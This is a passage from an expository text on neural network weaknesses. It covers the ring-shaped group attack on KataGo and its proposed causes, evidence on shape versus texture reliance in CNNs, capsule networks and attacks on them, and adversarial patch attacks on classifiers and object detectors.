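In 2023, Wu proposed an explanation based on how a stack of 3×3 kernels carries information across the board one point at a time, a process he compared to a game of telephone. Each layer has its own weights, so training has to find each step separately. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

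This method is correct when the stones form a line or a branching tree, because there is only one path between any two stones and information about each liberty reaches a stone only once. In a ring there are two paths, and the information can also travel all the way around and return to the stone where it started.

The following toy example illustrates the idea and is not a reconstruction of KataGo's network. Take 20 stones that form the outline of a 6×6 square, number them 0 to 19 around the ring, and give stones 0, 5 and 12 one liberty each. The group has three liberties. In every round, each stone sends a message to its clockwise neighbour, containing its own liberties plus the total it last received from the other side. It does the same anticlockwise. Each stone's estimate of the group's liberties is its own number plus the latest totals from both sides. If $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties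 next to stone *i*, the estimate at that stone after *t* rounds is

$$c_i(t)=\ell_i+\sum_{d=1}^{t}\big(\ell_{i+d}+\ell_{i-d}\big),$$

where the numbering continues around the ring, so that stone 20 is stone 0 again. Now cut the ring by replacing stone 10, which has no liberties, with an enemy stone. Messages stop at the cut. Stone 0 then arrives at these estimates:

| Rounds | Closed ring | Cut ring |
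|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 40 | 13 | 3 |

In the cut ring, the estimate reaches the correct value and stays there, while in the closed ring it is correct from round 8 to round 11 and then grows by six with every full circuit. Stopping early does not work in general, because the right round to stop depends on the size of the ring and where its liberties are. A program that evaluates a group with three liberties as if it had seven will not try to rescue it.

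A correct method would have to keep track of which stones it has already counted. Wu compares the mistake to a common programming error, in which code that explores a graph works on trees but fails on loops because it doesn't record which points it has visited. Keeping such a record would use more of the neural network's capacity, and ordinary training offers little reward for it. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape.

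Wu added non-convolutional components to KataGo that summarise the whole board within a single layer. They help the network judge, for example, who is ahead, but they do not record which liberties belong to which group, so the network still has to trace the stones.

### Evidence for the explanation

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. When he cut a ring and left the rest of the position as similar as possible, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. This held even when the inner group remained completely surrounded, and regardless of whether the ring's liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group. A reader had objected that KataGo solves many simpler problems involving interior liberties, so miscounting could not fully explain the failure. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the network fails specifically when a large ring is present.

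These tests show that the ring matters, but they don't show that the network double-counts liberties. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right and that convolution and the scarcity of examples were the main reasons for the weakness.

Wu described another possible mechanism in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually break it. The rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, where the group loops round and connects the stones on either side of the eye by another route. Both of its eyes look false but are real. If this explanation is right, the network would be misjudging eyes rather than liberties, but the underlying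 problem would again be a local rule that doesn't account for a distant connection. Wu also said that people are not entirely sure why networks make these errors.

To find where in the network rings start to matter, Wang and colleagues compared its activations, the numbers that each layer computes, on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26, though only in a few channels. Wang and colleagues then ran the ring position through a version of KataGo that had trained on such positions. Its activations differed from those of the original network in much the same channels.

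Those channels are therefore probably involved in the error. But the comparison doesn't show what they compute, because either a faulty liberty count or a faulty judgement of eyes could produce this pattern. To test Wu's explanation directly, researchers would have to find a liberty count inside the network and check whether it rises when a ring closes. According to a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network and joined the discussion of Wu's account, one group looked into a problem related to liberty counting but did not get very far.

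In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, RobertJasiek and lightvector (Wu's username) disagreed over how much anyone can infer without reverse-engineering the networks. Lightvector argued that all the programs share one faulty generalisation about which groups live. RobertJasiek objected that no one had reverse-engineered the networks to check whether they contain such a concept. Independently trained programs fail in the same way, which makes a common cause likely but doesn't identify it, because the programs share both a training method and an architecture.

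### A transformer with the same weakness

All the open-source programs that had lost to the attack used convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones probably did too. Wu had said that a transformer might or might not be vulnerable. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a vision transformer instead of a CNN, with a recipe similar to KataGo's. The transformer learned only from games against itself, so it could not have picked up the weakness from a convolutional program's games.

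The team estimated that the transformer reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, according to the project page *Vision transformer*. It lost the other after a complicated corner opening that has also troubled other Go programs.

The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, a convolutional program. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, and it won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the adversary had completed its inner group by move 49, the transformer closed the ring around it on move 248, and the adversary captured the ring on move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits. The transformer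 misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, where distances are much shorter.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness. They consider self-play training a likely cause, since playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions, though they also mention deep learning in general as a possible cause. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

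The transformer experiment shows that a network without a convolutional backbone can have the same weakness. It leaves open whether convolution makes a difference, because the transformer had 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 15,000 for KataGo, and was weaker for the same amount of computing per move. A more general form of the double-counting explanation could also still hold. Even with attention, a network has to learn which stones belong to one group, and it can learn a shortcut that fails on rings if rings are rare in its training games.

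Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) made a more closely matched comparison in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks of ten blocks each on the same million games between strong human players. One was entirely convolutional, and the other was a hybrid with transformer blocks in three of the ten places. Both then played the cyclic adversary from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board, with 30 games from each position. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of the games and the hybrid in 23.9%.

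They also had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error on the ring positions was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A network that output 0 (undecided) everywhere would have an error of about 1. The hybrid was therefore confidently wrong much less often, but on average it was no better than predicting 0 everywhere.

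These results suggest that attention helps, since the data and training were the same. But the comparison favours the hybrid, because the 24 positions came from games in which KataGo, a convolutional program, had failed, and the adversary had learned to exploit KataGo. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the hybrid. Further training had greatly raised the adversary's win rate against Tseng's transformer, so 23.9% is probably a poor guide to how the hybrid would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

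The hybrid was also better at another long-range problem, the ladder, which is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board. To find out what the networks had learned about ladders, Ju and colleagues froze their weights and trained only a small additional output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. It was right for 80.0% of test positions with the hybrid and 59.2% with the convolutional network. In one map of the hybrid's attention, a single attention head focused only on white stones that survived to the end of the game, although they were spread across the board. Ju and colleagues selected the heads they showed, so such maps can suggest what the network has learned but do not explain how it chooses its moves.

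### Training on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added more rings to its self-play training by starting 0.08% of games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported a dramatic improvement on many of these positions within two months. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. The convolutional network evidently learned much of what it had been missing once it had examples, which supports the view that scarce data was a large part of the problem.

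The attackers could also train further. On the project page *Early adversarial training*, Wang's team report that the ring weakness was much harder to fix than the passing loophole. After 1,155 more GPU-days of training, their adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing ring-shaped groups, but in a slightly different way. Tseng and colleagues later attacked KataGo's strongest networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The developers had added positions from the latest attacks to the training games for the May 2024 network, but a new adversary beat it by making the ring larger.

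Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, in which a KataGo network and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. The researchers then attacked the final defender with the adversary from the last round and a new one that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They named the new adversary after the many stones it left in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move.

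The table shows how often the adversaries in both studies won. The December 2023 result at 65,536 visits comes from the team's page *Positional adversarial training*.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
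| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" (no ring) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last-round ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | "Atari" ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | "Atari" ring | 4,096 | 4% |
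| Transformer | Original ring | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries took much less computing power to train than the programs they beat. The gift adversary needed 6% of the computing power that had gone into its target, the atari adversary less than 5%, and the last-round adversary 26%. Still, the defences made attacks harder. The atari adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days and had little success against deeper search, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts. Defending against a known attack took even less computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

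Human attackers also found the defended networks harder to beat. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first retrained attack, but with the larger ring he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

To explain why training on some rings does not protect against others, one participant in the discussion of Wu's account suggested that a convolutional network might be unable to recognise rings in general. It could then only learn to avoid them in a particular place, such as the top left corner, and would forget that lesson when the attacker moved to another corner. The forgetting part doesn't fit the nine-round experiment, where each defender could usually still beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits. The adversaries succeeded by finding new variations.

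The attack has a great many variations. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng's team, Wu listed some of the features that can change the outcome, including the size of the ring, the size of any eye it has, the state of the group inside it, and the liberties of every group in the fight. Self-play covers ordinary capturing races fairly well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings. An adversary needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges. Human beginners, by contrast, can learn to defend against the attack from a simple explanation.

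The gift attack shows that KataGo also has weaknesses unrelated to long distances. In this attack, KataGo needlessly sacrifices two stones, predicting that it can capture one back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's that should have died survives. Wu found that KataGo's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule, even though the network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network never learned when to apply it. The mistake takes only two or three moves, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

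Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers find faster ways to generate them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program, and updating a program while attackers are still probing it.

### KataGo's move to transformers

Wu told Go Magic that adding positions by hand has corrected the vast majority of KataGo's known errors, but he considers the research problem unsolved. Capturing races can involve so many combinations of liberties, eyes and groups that some large ring will still produce a wrong answer.

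KataGo has since moved away from convolution. Its first official release with transformer support came out on July 29, 2026, and in late August the developers began switching self-play to the new networks. The strongest network with a reliable rating on KataGo's volunteer training site is now a transformer. The developers describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all their predecessors, but their updates on the site do not mention ring-shaped groups. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that the new architecture alone will remove the weakness, although the transformer in that experiment had far less training than KataGo's convolutional networks. A fair test would require a new adversary trained against the current networks, because the original one had little success even against the vulnerable transformer of 2024.

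## Local features, object shape and the arrangement of parts

The Go programs misjudged an unusual overall shape made of ordinary local pieces. The same issue arises with photographs. An object usually consists of familiar parts in a particular arrangement, but a network can often guess the object from the parts alone.

### What pooling discards

Suppose a late layer has one feature map for eyes (*E*) and one for mouths (*M*), each with 3×3 positions. A face and a jumbled face might produce these maps:

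$$\text{face: }E=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\;M=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\text{jumble: }E=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}\;M=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Global average pooling turns both pictures into the same two numbers, 2/9 for eyes and 1/9 for mouths. Taking the maximum over each map gives 1 and 1 in both cases. No classifier that receives only these numbers can tell the pictures apart.

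One more convolution before the pooling would let the network distinguish the face from the jumble. Its kernel would have a weight of 1 on the two upper corners of the eye map and on the bottom centre of the mouth map. With a bias of −2 and a ReLU, the output would be 1 for the face and 0 for the jumble. A CNN can therefore represent the arrangement of parts as long as its receptive field covers them, but training may not produce such detectors if the parts alone are enough to lower the loss.

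### Classifying photographs from small windows

How far the parts alone can go is the subject of Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with 1×1 kernels in place of most 3×3 kernels, so that a unit in the last layer depends on a window of only 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. The network computes 2,048 features *h* for each window $x_p$, and a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ turns them into evidence for class *c*. The score for the whole image is the average over all *P* windows:

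$$\ell_c(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_c\cdot h(x_p).$$

The order of the windows doesn't affect this sum, so a picture of five loose wheels would score higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

BagNets still do well on ImageNet. With 33-pixel windows, their top five guesses included the right class for 87.6% of images. The figure was 80.5% with 17-pixel windows, about the same as for AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. BagNets often identify a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

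This shows that classifying ImageNet images hardly requires information about how parts are arranged, but ordinary CNNs might use it anyway. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 mostly does not. They scrambled images in a way that kept local statistics but destroyed the overall layout, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognize. They also masked several patches of an image, first separately and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking well-separated patches together equals the sum of their separate effects, and this was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts more, and the scrambling method does not work on ResNets, so the VGG-16 result may not hold to the same degree for deeper networks.

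### Cat shapes with elephant skin

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to shape in much the way people are. In photographs, though, shape and texture nearly always go together. To separate them, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to give one object the surface of another, producing images such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four CNNs sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. The images were made only from originals that all four networks classified correctly.

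Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Both people and networks also gave many answers that matched neither.

Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training data. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture. Classifying the repainted images also requires larger windows. When trained and tested on them, ResNet-50 had the right class in its top five predictions for 79.0% of images, compared with 10.0% for the 9-pixel BagNet. On ordinary ImageNet, the figures were 92.9% and 70.0%.

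"Shape" can mean the outline of a whole object or the curve of one small part, and a network might use only the small curves. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested this on six black silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised. They first cut up the silhouettes and rearranged the parts. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for five of the six, and for the sixth, a shirt, its answer was "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged figures for one second named 23% of them. Baker and colleagues then kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these figures, while VGG-19 recognised none.

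The sample was only six pictures. The arrangement of parts also had some effect on the network, since its average probability for the right label was 2.26 times higher before the parts were moved. The sawtooth edge added a misleading cue, because several of VGG-19's answers were curly-haired dogs. Still, a silhouette has no surface texture, so the network must have recognised these objects by pieces of contour.

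### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the cue-conflict result. They object that the borrowed textures also carry colour and bits of contour, and that texture covers more area than shape because it fills the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on small pictures of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape. A network's preference between two conflicting cues also does not show how much it depends on either in an ordinary photograph.

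Other experiments support the point about the background. Baker and colleagues made conflict images with the texture confined to the silhouette, and VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's in only 23 of 40. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the background texture from cue-conflict images, and the measured preference for shape rose across 86 models. For ordinary CNNs, the rise was about as large as the rise from training on repainted images.

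Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from about 800 photographs, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the intact images. ConvNeXt is a CNN from 2022, and CLIP is a training method in which a model learns to match images with captions.

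| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the gap between them comes from training. But modern training does not always prevent a large drop in accuracy. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two compact CNNs, kept only 24.0% and 21.7% of their accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle.

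The case against texture is weaker than it looks from the table. By Burgert and colleagues' own measure, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, so a network could keep 80% of its accuracy and still depend on texture a good deal. The shuffle also disrupts local features as well as the arrangement of parts. In a 6×6 grid the tiles are 37 pixels wide, and a 33-pixel window fits inside one in only about 2% of its possible positions. The shuffle would therefore put a seam through nearly every window of a BagNet, even though a BagNet makes no use of arrangement. The 3×3 shuffle hardly affected people's performance, so neither people nor networks needed the global layout on these images.

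The same tests gave different results in other fields. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour. This evidence contradicts the claim that CNNs have a built-in preference for texture. It better supports the claim that CNNs with basic ImageNet training classify mainly from local features, and that short stretches of contour matter at least as much as surface texture.

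### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

None of these experiments shows how well a model can use the arrangement of parts when it has to. Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried to measure this in 2022 by flipping the lower half of silhouettes. Elder told YFile, York University's news site, that networks, unlike people, do not see objects through the configuration of their parts. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip does not work on symmetrical shapes, and designed a stricter test.

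One test uses 72 pairs of animal pictures made with an image generator. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one order, for example, and an elephant in another. A model scores a point only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs.

The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so features at the seams between pieces do not reveal the correct answer. ResNet-50 scored 16.7% because, even in its last layer, its representations of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were more alike than those of two wolves made of different pieces.

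A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training scored 23.6%, little better than ResNet-50. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower. Attention alone is evidently not enough for a high score, and how a model is trained matters more. The top scores all came from transformers, but all the models with language training were transformers too, so the comparison doesn't show whether a CNN with the same training would do as well.

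Doshi and colleagues also tested whether the best models need long-distance connections. They used DINOv2, a transformer that was trained without labels and scored 61.1%. In one layer at a time, they limited attention so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. This sharply lowered the score in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby patches made little difference.

### Capsules

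Geoffrey Hinton had long objected to pooling on related grounds. He argued that a system should recognise an object by checking that its parts fit together, and that it needs their positions, sizes and orientations to do this. Pooling discards that information. These properties change with the viewpoint, but the relation between each part and the whole stays the same, so a network could learn that relation once and use it from any viewpoint.

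*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), by Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton, turned the idea into a network. Its units are capsules, which output vectors instead of single numbers. The length of the vector stands for the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction for properties such as orientation. Each part capsule $u_i$ makes a prediction, or vote, for every possible whole *j* by way of a learned matrix, $\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i$. Routing then works out which votes agree. It starts with all $b_{ij}$ at zero and repeats these steps a few times:

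$$c_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}},\qquad s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i},\qquad v_j=\frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|},\qquad b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+\hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j.$$

The coefficient $c_{ij}$ is the share of part *i*'s output that goes to whole *j*. The third step squashes the sum of the votes to a length below 1, and the last step raises the share of any vote that points in the same direction as the result.

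Suppose there are three parts and two candidate wholes, a face and a house. All three parts vote (2, 0) for the face, but their votes for the house, also of length 2, point in directions 120 degrees apart. In the first round every share is ½, so the weighted face votes add up to (3, 0), which squashes to a length of 9/10, and the house votes cancel to zero. Each $b$ for the face then rises by 2 · 0.9 = 1.8, which lifts its share from 50% to 86%. After the second round the face capsule has a length of 0.96 and the house capsule still has a length of 0. Jumbling the parts of the face would scatter its votes like the house votes.

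Trained capsule networks do not seem to work quite like this. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) reports measurements on a network with 16 capsules in most layers. In two of those layers, a capsule had on average fewer than two effective targets across images. The routing therefore barely changed from one image to the next, whereas the theory requires the network to assemble parts into wholes separately for each image.

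The evidence that capsule networks handle changes in viewpoint better than CNNs has not held up either. In a standard test, networks train on ordinary handwritten digits and then classify digits that are rotated, sheared, stretched or shifted. The original capsule network reached 79% and the CNN it was compared with reached 66%, but that CNN ended in fully connected layers. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, gave a CNN the capsule network's own convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling, and it reached 94.1% with fewer than half as many weights. In a simplified capsule network, removing the routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. The CNN with pooling, the operation Hinton objected to, was therefore the most accurate, though the test used single digits, where the arrangement of parts matters much less than in the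 anagrams.

### Attacks on capsule networks

Hinton and his colleagues reported in 2018 that capsule networks resisted white-box attacks better than CNNs, and a second group found the same in 2019. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) then compared the two designs under four attacks, using pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy. The attacks had no fixed budget, so the researchers measured the average L2 size of the change that misled each network.

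On handwritten digits, all four attacks needed larger changes to fool the capsule network than to fool the CNN. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, three of the four needed smaller changes for the capsule network. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, needed an average change of 0.23 for the capsule network and 0.37 for the CNN. Only universal perturbations needed a larger change for the capsule network (2.70) than for the CNN (2.45). Also in 2019, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues used a black-box attack to mislead capsule networks on German traffic signs (*CapsAttacks*).

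In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that routing had made capsule networks look more robust in early results than they were. A gradient attack has to backpropagate through every round of routing, which may distort the gradient without making the network any safer. Their vote attack therefore leaves out the routing. It averages the votes for each class, squashes the average and runs PGD on the result. The complete network, including routing, then classifies the altered image.

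One study compared a ResNet-18 with a capsule network built on the same layers, using CIFAR-10 images with each pixel value changed by at most 0.031. Ordinary PGD reduced the ResNet's accuracy to zero and the capsule network's from 92.8% to 17.3%. The vote attack reduced the capsule network's accuracy further, to 4.8%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the capsule network's accuracy was 34.8% under ordinary PGD and 8.1% under the vote attack.

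Gu and colleagues do not call the remaining difference an advantage, because the capsule network has more weights and a better attack might eliminate the difference. It disappeared after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet's accuracy was 43.9% under PGD and the capsule network's was 43.7% under the vote attack. The capsule network was also less accurate on clean images, at 75.0% against the ResNet's 79.5%.

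Researchers had also used capsule networks to detect adversarial examples. During training, the network learns to reconstruct the input from the capsule of the correct class, so a poor reconstruction can indicate tampering. On small pictures of clothing, Gu and colleagues combined the vote attack with a second objective that kept the reconstruction close to the input. The attack misled the network on 95.6% of images and did so undetected on 86.1%.

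### Shape and resistance to attack

Training on repainted images makes networks more robust to accidental damage such as noise, fog and blur. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ordinary and repainted images together, its error score on a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption fell from 76.7 to 69.3. These tests did not include adversarial attacks, in which the changes are chosen deliberately. A preference for shape may not be the reason for the improvement on corrupted images, because Burgert and colleagues cite work in which repainting improved robustness independently of any such preference.

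Doshi and colleagues compared CNNs that had undergone adversarial training at different strengths, and found that the stronger the attacks in training, the more often the network chose shape over texture. This is probably because a small perturbation can alter a fine pattern more easily than an outline, so training against attacks makes fine patterns less useful. The networks' scores on the anagrams hardly changed, however, so depending less on texture had not made them better at using the arrangement of parts.

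Across all 86 models, anagram scores had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for the preference for shape. The models also differ in data, size and training, so this does not show that one causes the other, and random noise is a much weaker test than PGD. So far there is no good evidence that reliance on shape by itself makes a model harder to attack, and no strong reason to expect it. A network that recognises outlines still computes them from pixel values, and the many small effects that Goodfellow and colleagues described can add up in that computation too.

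## Patch attacks and the few places they need to reach

FGSM and PGD usually spread tiny changes over the whole picture. A patch attack changes only one small region, so an attacker can carry it out with a printed sticker. A patch on 3% of the pixels is usually enough to mislead an ordinary CNN, even though most of the evidence for the right answer remains in the image. This is partly because the final average doesn't limit how much one position can contribute, and partly because wide receptive fields let the patch affect distant positions.

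### How four positions can outweigh forty-five

ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 image to a grid of 7×7 positions before global average pooling, so its score for a class is, as in a BagNet, an average of local scores, here 49 of them. Let $d_i$ be the amount by which the score for the right class exceeds the score for some wrong class at position *i*. The network's overall margin is

$$m=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}d_i.$$

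Suppose a patch controls four positions and lowers $d_i$ by Δ at each. The margin becomes $m-4\Delta/49$, so the wrong class wins once

$$\Delta>\frac{49}{4}\,m=12.25\,m.$$

To overcome a margin of 2, each of the four positions has to shift by more than 24.5. Ordinary image content might never produce such a value, but averaging does not prevent it. If the network clipped every local score to between 0 and 10, each $d_i$ could change by at most 20. Four positions could then move the margin by at most 80/49, or about 1.6, so the network would still give the right answer.

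*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured both effects in ResNet-50 with a square patch on 3% of the pixels. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack caused errors on 99.1% of images. The share of positions that favoured a wrong class rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. This rise was far larger than the patch's share of the image because each position has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, and most of these fields include the patch. Nearly 44% of positions still favoured the right class, but the average was wrong because the patch created extremely large scores for the wrong class.

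### One patch for any scene

An attacker with a sticker does not know exactly where it will appear in the picture or how large it will be. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, therefore optimised a single patch over many situations at once:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants, and *A* pastes the patch *p* into image *x* at location *l* after applying a transformation *t*, such as rotation or scaling. Each training step draws a random image, location and transformation, then adjusts the patch to make the chosen class more probable. The resulting patch is a universal perturbation confined to one region. Weight sharing probably makes the search easier, since a pattern that produces strong features in one corner of an image produces similar features in another.

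Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana on it, and VGG-16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed patch on the table, the network classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, and it kept much of its effect when they disguised it as a tie-dye peace sign. They argue that the patch works because an ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real object.

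### Patches that do not touch the object

An object detector marks and labels every object in a picture, so Brown and colleagues expected it to label a toaster patch as a toaster without affecting its other detections. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) showed in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that a patch designed to affect the detection of other objects can do so. They attacked YOLOv2, a convolutional detector that processes the whole image in one pass, with a 100×100 pixel patch in the top left corner of a 416×416 image, less than 6% of the area. They tested it only on images where no object of the target class overlapped the patch.

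The attack lowers the probability of the target class where its objects appear. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. Saha and colleagues ignored false detections at the patch so that the score reflected the effect on real objects. With one patch per class, mAP on new images fell from 76.9 to 56.2. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79.3 to 29.7 and for trains from 87.6 to 42.1, while dining tables were almost unaffected. In a similar test with a separate patch for each image, a white square, random noise or an unrelated object in the same corner had practically no effect. On street scenes from the KITTI dataset, the score fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians.

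Saha and colleagues limited the detector's use of context by replacing the kernels in its late layers with 1×1 kernels. The patch then made no difference (59.55 without it, 59.57 with it), but the detector had lost 17 points on clean images. Part of that loss has causes other than missing context, because smaller kernels also reduce the model's capacity and shrink its receptive field, which no longer covers large objects.

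A milder remedy keeps the architecture and changes the training. It uses gradients to measure how much each detection depends on features outside the object's box, and penalises that dependence. The resulting detector scored 76.1 on clean images and 64.8 under attack. The change recovered about 40% of the drop caused by the attack and lowered the clean score by less than one point.

Trying to spot the patch was less successful. Saha and colleagues trained a second network to recognise patched images, and its accuracy was 98.3%. When they optimised the patch to mislead this network as well, its accuracy fell to 5.5%, and the patch still brought the detector's mAP down to 57.7. Other defences without a proof have failed in the same way against attackers who knew about them.

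### A single pixel

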